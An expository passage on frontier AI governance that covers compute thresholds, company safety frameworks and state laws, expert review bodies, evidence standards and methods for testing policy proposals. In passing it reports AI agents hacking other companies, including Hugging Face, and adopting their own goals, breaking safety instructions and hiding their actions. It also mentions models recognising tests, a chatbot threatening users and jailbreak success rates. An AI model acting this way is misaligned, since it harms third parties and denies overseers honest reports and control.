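Outside experts have developed two alternatives for the Commission. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method for combining a model's scores on several standard tests into one measure of ability. Another study in the series, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model. Both measures are closer to what regulators care about than a count of operations, but test scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release.

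### From company policies to legal duties

Company safety frameworks began in September 2023 with what METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, called a responsible scaling policy. A company would state which model abilities it could handle safely with its existing safeguards. It would promise to test its models for more dangerous abilities, and to halt if it found them before its safeguards were strong enough.

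Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. The company defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Biologists had based their levels on long experience with real organisms and infections, while Anthropic was preparing for abilities that no model yet had and left its higher levels to be defined later.

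*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Britain asked companies about their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI largely described its own internal approach. The Seoul commitments later spread the practice of having a safety framework to more companies, and three sets of rules incorporated it in 2025.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
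|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 |
| Main targets | Models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Framework | Write one, set risk limits and assess each model against them | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
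| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but doesn't mention safety frameworks by name. Those appear in the Code, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

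SB 53 requires developers to explain in a framework how they define dangerous abilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. It concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a maximum level of risk for a model.

Earlier bills were stricter. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the act close to California's law. The bans required someone to judge when a risk was unreasonable, and the methods for doing that were immature. Requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks takes much less evidence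 to justify, and it gives outsiders documents to examine.

### What lawmakers knew about frameworks

By the time Newsom signed SB 53, there was some evidence that frameworks change what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough for its policy to require them. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with an agent that might have helped people make biological weapons.

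There was also evidence for particular safeguards. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that attempts to extract forbidden answers succeeded 86% of the time in automated tests without a new filter and 4.4% of the time with it. However, the company was testing its own product, and a framework need not include such a filter.

Nobody had shown that developers with safety frameworks caused less harm than developers without them. Showing this would have been very difficult, because there were few leading developers and most already had frameworks.

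Narayanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared five American proposals, including SB 1047, *Frontier AI Regulation* and OpenAI's approach. Most relied on skilled staff and on company processes and frameworks, but the proposals differed on which techniques reduce risk most effectively. Lawmakers who required a framework could therefore cite broad support for having one, but much less agreement on what it should contain.

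### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original commitments in 2023.

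SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, did not prevent the change. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but not if the company removed the promise first. The EU Code is somewhat stricter because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for "acceptable", though the Commission can question those criteria.

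### How a provisional rule becomes permanent

Drafters have good reasons to copy a threshold from an earlier rule. It has already survived one round of objections, and companies can comply more easily when two governments use the same definition. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to match the wording of the American order. The Biden administration used 10^26 again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that Trump's officials later dropped. California and New York then put the number into their laws.

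Each new use of a compute threshold makes the number look better supported, even if nobody has added evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that scholars, AI companies and governments have all backed compute thresholds. Their agreement is a reason to take the method seriously, but it doesn't show whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

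Companies then hire compliance staff, set up records of their training runs and write the documents the law requires. After that, changing the rule would cost them money even if the new rule were better, and a firm just outside the current limit has a particular reason to defend it. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 and could meet much of the law by improving them. Legislators could therefore require frameworks without imposing a heavy burden, but this also limits how much the law could change those companies' behaviour.

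The best defence of both rules is that legislators have to draw a line somewhere before the evidence is complete. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told ABC News that it was fair to criticise the thresholds for missing their target, but that this was a poor argument for doing nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". No government derived a voting age of 18 from a measurement either, but the rule works because everyone can apply it. A ban or a licence would need a stronger justification for the exact figure than a duty to report does.

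This defence also assumes that somebody will update the threshold later. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update its definitions regularly, but Trump revoked the order before that happened. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them. The European Commission can act more quickly, much as the NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a new threshold, and the longer it takes, the more models the threshold chosen in 2023 will cover.

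## Expert bodies that review evidence for governments

The European Commission can change its compute threshold at any time, but first it needs advice on what the evidence supports. Governments can get this kind of advice by relying on journal and conference referees, commissioning a report from one eminent person, paying a permanent office of analysts, or setting up an international panel.

### Peer review

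A journal's editor chooses a paper's referees, who are usually unpaid researchers in the same field. In AI, conferences matter more than journals. Bommasani (2025) reports in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the best-known conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. It decides on them in about four months.

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how consistent its decisions are. In 2014 they sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of those the other had accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected more than three-quarters of those papers. A larger test in 2021 gave similar results. Acceptance at NeurIPS is therefore some evidence of a paper's quality, but an official should not rely heavily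 on a single decision.

Waiting for peer review also has drawbacks, and American agencies often decided not to wait during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints in COVID-19 Policy*, Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues examined 600 preprints that two federal publications had cited in 2020 and 2021. They compared each preprint's abstract with that of the version later published in a journal.

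| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Preprints cited | 600 |
| Later published in a journal | 486 |
| Published abstract had changes that could alter guidance | 105 |
| Changes bore on the guidance actually given | 44 |
| Updated | 9 |

A change counted as significant if, for example, the published version reached a different conclusion about whether a treatment worked. The team then read the official guidance to see whether the new result would have changed it. It would not have done so for 61 of the 105 papers with significant changes, mostly because the guidance was too general or because cautious officials had relied on several sources. The other 44 papers are 42% of those with significant changes, but only 9% of those published.

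Referees may not have caused the changes, since authors often add new data before publication. The agencies also seem to have chosen their preprints well, because journals published 81% of those they cited, compared with about 21% of all COVID-19 preprints. Using preprints was reasonable when people were dying and little else was available. The clearer failure came afterwards, when the agencies did not correct most of the guidance that needed it. The Congressional Research Service handled its briefing on Toner-Rodgers's preprint better.

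### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members had no technical advisers of their own and often had to depend on the president's. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between Democrats and Republicans, oversaw the office. Committees requested studies, and OTA's staff appointed a panel of outside experts and interested parties to advise on each one. The reports set out several options and what each would probably achieve, but did not recommend one. OTA published about 750 reports and studies on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests.

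OTA showed it could resist pressure when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a sceptical 1984 background paper on Reagan's missile defence programme. The physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, had written the paper. OTA asked outside experts to examine it and then stood by it.

OTA closed in September 1995, after a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending began with Congress's own budget. The office cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which often took more than a year, could arrive after Congress had voted. Some Republicans also still resented its work on missile defence, although others, led by Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save the office. The complaint about speed was partly fair, but speeding up OTA's work would have addressed it better than closing the office.

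No single body replaced OTA, and several attempts to revive it have failed. The Congressional Research Service writes quick summaries, and the National Academies conduct long studies when an agency or Congress pays for them. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Its assessments, some of them on AI, offer policy options, as OTA's did. Members of Congress can therefore still get a careful study of an AI proposal, but someone has to request it, and members don't have to wait for the results before acting.

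### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill was a distinguished mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics. He had no stake in AI, but no experience of it either.

His 1973 report divided the field into three parts. He supported research on automating particular tasks and research that used computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the third part, which tried to connect the other two by building general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. His main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. If a program has 30 choices at each step, it faces 900 possible sequences after two steps and 729 million after six, so a method that works on a toy problem may be hopeless on a real one.

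The Council printed replies from AI researchers alongside the report, and the BBC broadcast a debate. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, objected that AI was a science of intelligent behaviour in its own right and did not need to be justified by its usefulness to factories or brain scientists. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were working on ways to limit it.

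British support for AI shrank to a few universities and did not fully recover until the 1980s. People still dispute how much of this Lighthill caused, since American funders were also losing patience with AI around the same time. The historian Jon Agar argued in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill had always believed the best research stayed close to practical problems. If Agar is right, the Council used the report partly to support a view it already held, which is close to what Newson and colleagues call symbolic use.

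Lighthill was right that researchers had promised far more than their methods could deliver. But general-purpose AI arrived about half a century later, mostly through learning from huge amounts of data, an approach that hardly featured in the debate. A reviewer can judge existing methods correctly and still give a funder poor guidance about the whole field. Publishing the replies was the best part of the process, because readers could see what the field's experts disputed.

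### The International AI Safety Report

An *evidence synthesis* weighs many studies, including conflicting ones, so it depends less on one person's judgement. The largest on AI safety is the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley in 2023. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 after about a year's work.

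More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then senior scientists, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel reviewed a full draft. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of the panel. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not among those countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that commented, but the writers decided which comments to accept. The writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations, and do not require peer review. This lets them use recent preprints but leaves more to their discretion.

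The report found that AI capabilities had kept improving, especially in mathematics and programming, and that pre-release tests had become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested. It found strong evidence for some harms, such as criminal use of AI-generated content, and much weaker evidence for others. It said that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it.

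That last finding looked less reassuring after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't contradict the report, but a minister who had read only the February edition would have been poorly prepared for it. Shorter updates between editions are meant to keep the report current. The November 2025 update found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice was uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

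### The UN scientific panel

The UN's panel has a broader mandate, covering AI's benefits, its economic effects and human rights, but excluding military uses. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members for three years, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members serve in a personal capacity, but some come from companies and governments, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

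The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) concludes that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it makes biological attacks more likely. The first full report is due in 2027.

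The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also work quickly. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the panel released a brief on how the company's agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports two findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious worry was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about that outcome as reassurance.

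The panel produced its brief faster than physicists reported on Reagan's beam weapons, which took them four years. But the panel released the brief unedited as world leaders gathered in New York, so governments should treat the brief as an early assessment that later evidence may change.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. He fears that policies based on this definition will overlook their responsibility. The definition does leave them out, but he acknowledges that its wording follows earlier definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act. That act still imposes duties on developers.

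The two international reviews overlap in membership. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Officials should therefore not count agreement between the two as separate confirmations. Bengio has also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, launched the campaign for international red lines. They may be right about both, and dozens of other experts share the work, but a government that opposes those measures has an easy reason to dismiss the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

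### Whether the reviews assess remedies

A government choosing a policy needs to know whether the danger is real and whether the remedy works. Both international reviews cover remedies, but much less than they cover risks.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewers | Typical time | Treatment of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Editors or conference organisers | Four months to two years | Checks one paper at a time |
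| OTA | Its staff | Often more than a year | Compared policy options |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate the advisory panel | About a year | Assesses technical safeguards and company practices |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | Two months for a brief, a year for a full report | Lists types of rule; plans to study how well they work |

Bengio and colleagues devote one of their three chapters to managing risks. They find, for example, that safeguards against harmful requests have improved, but users can still sometimes get around them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. They recommend no policies. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no way to measure anything, and others measure only inputs, such as money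 or training.

Neither review examines a particular proposal, such as Plan A or the auditors required by the 2026 Accord. The main obstacle is that hardly anyone has done studies of AI proposals that a panel could review. Both bodies also avoid prescribing policy, but they could still tell governments what a measure would probably achieve without telling them to adopt it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follows the same rule, and one of its three working groups deals entirely with ways of limiting climate change.

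### Building consensus at NeurIPS

An evidence synthesis can report where experts agree, but it does little to increase that agreement. Bommasani argues that no institution builds consensus among experts on AI policy and that NeurIPS should. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and AI researchers respect it more than they respect summits, where politics dominates.

He takes the IPCC as his model. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a smaller group chooses the authors for their expertise and a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. They express uncertainty in fixed terms, so "very likely" always means a probability of at least 90%. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

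Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start smaller, with a permanent working group, a special category for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The first two topics he proposes are which safety tests are trustworthy and how lawmakers should set thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art tests, for example, but no scientific body has said which tests those are.

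Some researchers will object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, or that AI experts disagree too much. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy and that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too. People can agree on how to measure the dangers even when they disagree about the dangers themselves.

The proposal has weaknesses that are harder to answer. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this, but rules designed for reviewing a single paper may not be strong enough for a statement that could cost those companies billions. Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus leads it to play down extreme outcomes, which are what AI experts disagree about most. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether a safety test is valid, but they have no special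 knowledge of whether a law is enforceable. The surveys are still worth trying because they are cheap and, unlike an open letter, could record dissenting views.

### How medicine grades evidence

Anyone synthesising evidence first needs a way to decide how much weight to give each piece. Bommasani points out that public health has a mature method for this and AI does not. The method, GRADE, rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low.

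Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if:

- the studies have flaws that could bias their results
- their results conflict
- they examined different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones that matter
- they were too small to give a precise answer
- researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished

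They can raise the rating for observational studies, for example if the effect is very large.

Reviewers could apply this approach to AI, for example to Anthropic's test of its filter against attempts to extract forbidden answers. As a controlled comparison, the test might start with a high rating. It would probably lose a level because automated attacks differ from those of a determined person, and perhaps another because the company tested its own product. Certainty about how well the filter works in real use would then be low, despite the very large effect in the test. Evidence on a worldwide halt to AI development would rate very low, because nobody has tried one.

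GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. It allows doctors to strongly recommend something on weak evidence in a few situations, such as when a patient's life is in danger or the alternative might be catastrophic. A government that used a similar system could act on an uncertain AI risk while admitting how weak the evidence was. But someone would have to adapt the method first, because a drug trial remains useful for decades, while a test of one AI model may be of little use in judging the next.

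### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 seventeen researchers, with Bommasani as lead author, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting rules that would be hard to reverse. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and the investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines.

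*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

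Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on a food ingredient limits what a manufacturer may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labeling requirements do for food manufacturers. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. They list 15 process goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

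The distinction is useful, and it answers much of the case for waiting. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible", but this is less convincing because they give no estimate. A required report can be useless if nobody has a good method for the test it describes. Their list also would not settle what to do if a serious danger were close, since a process rule can reveal that a model is dangerous without stopping its release.

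Like Tran and colleagues, Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The researchers should have disclosed those ties, and a later version of their argument lists company roles, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) largely agrees with Casper and colleagues but concedes that the tobacco comparison has limits because some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own products.

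The California report of June 2025 takes a position between the two sides, although Bommasani was also one of its lead writers. Newsom requested it in the month of his veto from three academics, including Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs. They published a draft after six months, invited comments and finished three months later. Bommasani and colleagues keep the commitment to evidence and recommend considering marginal risk. But they count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so a state could act before people are harmed. As an example, they note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause enormous damage.

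The nuclear weapon example is less helpful than it looks because physicists have a well-tested theory for predicting what such a weapon will do, and there is no comparable theory for predicting how a more capable AI system will behave. The report's practical advice does not depend on the comparison. It adopts a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish their safety practices, outsiders would check them, and the state would protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm. Most of these are process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues want.

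Senator Wiener drew on the report when he revised SB 53, and Newsom signed the bill three months after the report was published. The law requires frameworks and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require an independent assessment. California therefore adopted more of the report's advice on trust than of its advice on verification.

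## Ways to test a single proposal before it is adopted

A legislator who must vote on a proposal next month cannot wait a year for an international panel. Some quicker methods need little more than the proposal's text and a few people willing to look for its faults. Others test a safety method directly or keep checking a rule after it takes effect.

### Listing what has to be true

Narayanan and colleagues divide a proposal into four parts: why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then ask three questions about whether the parts fit together.

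1. Which risks matter, and who should have the main responsibility for oversight?
2. Do the people and organisations that the proposal relies on exist, and can they do the work?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

One way to test a proposal is to list the assumptions that have to be true for it to work. A law that relies on outside auditors, for example, will work only if there are enough qualified auditors and companies let them see what they need.

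Narayanan's team tried this on five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: *Frontier AI Regulation*, SB 1047, OpenAI's account of its own approach, a framework from four US senators, and *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a plan by three civil society groups. Four of the five assumed that the government had the staff for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four assumed that outside auditors could already assess frontier models, and four assumed that developers could put general guidance into practice. All five depended on companies disclosing information about how they develop AI. Only SB 1047 assumed that a developer could completely shut a model down.

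The researchers doubt some of these assumptions, citing evidence that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards. This weakness in auditing could therefore undermine several laws, but training auditors would help several at once. The White House Accord rests on the same assumption about auditors.

The method finds assumptions but doesn't test them, and Narayanan's team chose not to judge which proposals were good. If a proposal doesn't mention an assumption, its authors may reject that assumption or may never have thought of it. The researchers also left out timing, because the proposals rarely specified the order of their measures. This is a serious gap for officials, because a duty to hire auditors works badly if it starts before anyone has agreed what an audit should cover.

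### Scenario scrutiny

The group behind *AI 2027* proposed a more demanding exercise in October 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, its members ask anyone with a proposal to write out a plausible future in which somebody tries it and it makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone involved could do better by acting differently. A writer who cannot reach a good outcome without an unlikely turn of events has probably found a fault. The post describes six kinds:

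- The proposal only appeals to values that nobody opposes. Someone who calls for "democratic" international development of AI may have no plan for it.
- It relies on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers displaced by earlier machines, but AI that can do all intellectual work could also do many of the jobs they retrain for.
- It ignores what happens after it succeeds. People who want America to beat China to human-level AI seldom explain what America should do with a lead that might last a year.
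- Somebody fails to follow their own incentives for no clear reason. A country that signs a treaty reluctantly may look for ways around it.
- Its parts contradict each other.
- It misses the main problem.

While drafting a scenario for its next policy plan, which became Plan A, the group had the United States and China agree to pause development. It then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so earlier in the story it added a crash programme to build that technology.

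The group's example of a proposal that misses the main problem is legal liability for AI companies. In the *AI 2027* story, a company has to decide whether to shut down an AI it does not trust while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. Supporters of liability can answer that they want to prevent more ordinary harms, and the group accepts this. It suggests that anyone making a modest proposal imagine a future in which the proposal matters, then ask how much they had to distort the story to make it matter.

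The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks to writing a detailed story about the future. Readers may argue about details that do not matter, busy officials can read a list of principles faster than a story, and writing the story can make its author overconfident. The project thinks the largest drawback may be that authors become attached to one future, which may be unlikely even if it is their best guess, so it recommends writing several stories.

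Authors also choose who misbehaves in their own stories, which may be why Plan A allows for Chinese cheating but not for a reckless American president. It would be better for a critic to write the parts where things go wrong. Even then, a proposal that survives the exercise has met only a minimum requirement. The group compares the exercise to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps a client reject bad offers but does not guarantee a good building.

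### Testing a policy in several futures

*AI Scenarios 2030*, a report the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026, has officials start with five ready-made futures and test their policy in each.

The office built its first set of futures in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Its futures range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and most security measures work, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual work and some systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

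None of the futures includes any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask what it would change. For example, a national retraining scheme might help many of the displaced workers in "Slow Burn", where AI displaces workers only in certain sectors. In "Transformation Economy", AI does most tasks without people and the profits go largely overseas. The scheme would have many more applicants and fewer jobs to prepare them for, and the Treasury might have less tax revenue to pay for it. Officials might still adopt the scheme, but they would know which conditions to watch for.

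The report gives no probabilities for the futures, so a policy that works in four of them is not necessarily better than one that works only in the most likely or most dangerous one. Officials also can't use the exercise to find out whether a policy's mechanism works. If they wrongly believe that a course makes people employable, they will assume it does in all five futures.

### Measuring whether a safety method adds anything

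Some proposals promise a result that researchers can measure. For example, a developer might claim that a new training method makes models safer because it raises their scores on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. But scores can also rise because the models have become more capable in general.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, takes its title from their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. The paper offered a four-step calculation to check for this.

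1. Test many language models on standard benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning.
2. Combine each model's results into one capability score. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighting that best captures how the models differ.
3. Rank the models by that score, and again by their score on a safety benchmark.
4. Calculate how closely the rankings agree, using Spearman's correlation.

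If no models tie, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Ren's team found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general ability. Such a benchmark can still measure something valuable, but its scores would probably rise without any special safety effort, so a high score is a poor reason to fund or require a particular method.

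Later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. When the researchers gave accuracy on safe and unsafe records equal weight, R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16. Whether R-Judge measures safety or general knowledge therefore depends partly on how researchers score it.

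A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's official score. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama 3.1 8B did best at avoiding harmful tasks and worst at recognising safe records. It was also one of the weakest on a science test, so its good result on harmful tasks may partly reflect inability. That benchmark counts how much of a harmful task a model completes, and a weak model may try and fail.

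This disagreement seems to be common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same ability usually ranked models similarly, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The paper cautions that this need not mean the safety benchmarks are bad, since safety may have many separate parts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that greater ability can make a model less safe. For example, GPT-5 could produce dangerous weapon designs that GPT-2 was too weak to produce.

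*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater general ability alone would predict. Officials can check whether a proposed method has this kind of effect by asking for results from the same model with and without it, on several safety benchmarks and one test of general ability. Anthropic made the with-and-without comparison when it tested its filter against forbidden answers.

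### Checks after adoption

Governments can also make a proposal's mistakes easier to find and correct, most simply by running a pilot. In the late 1990s Mexico started paying poor rural families whose children attended school and health clinics. It chose at random which of about 500 villages would get the payments first, so researchers could compare those villages with the rest. School enrolment rose more in the villages with payments. This evidence helped the programme survive a change of governing party in 2000.

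AI rules seldom allow such a clean comparison, but a government can still define success in advance. For example, it could test the Accord's auditors by having specialists plant known faults in a company's safety controls and counting how many the auditors find.

An expiry date forces legislators to decide again. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly renewed the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates can therefore become a formality, and they favour opponents of a good rule, who only have to delay the vote. The decision to renew a rule should depend on a result, such as the share of planted faults that auditors found.

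A scheduled review suits rules that contain a number. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update, by regulation, the definition of which models it covered, starting in 2027. Under SB 53, such a change requires new legislation. The choice of reviewer matters as much as the schedule, as Utah found when it let a council created to develop fusion make decisions about cold fusion funding.

### Amodei's waiting period

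On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for a federal law on frontier AI. He proposes that companies assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

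The most unusual measure is a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. Amodei wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Developers already use AI for much of their research, so he needs a line between ordinary help and full automation, and he thinks a wait is a promising way to draw it. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the broader reason that AI abilities must improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small.

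Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

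Within a day, Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, had estimated the effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these medians, all very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

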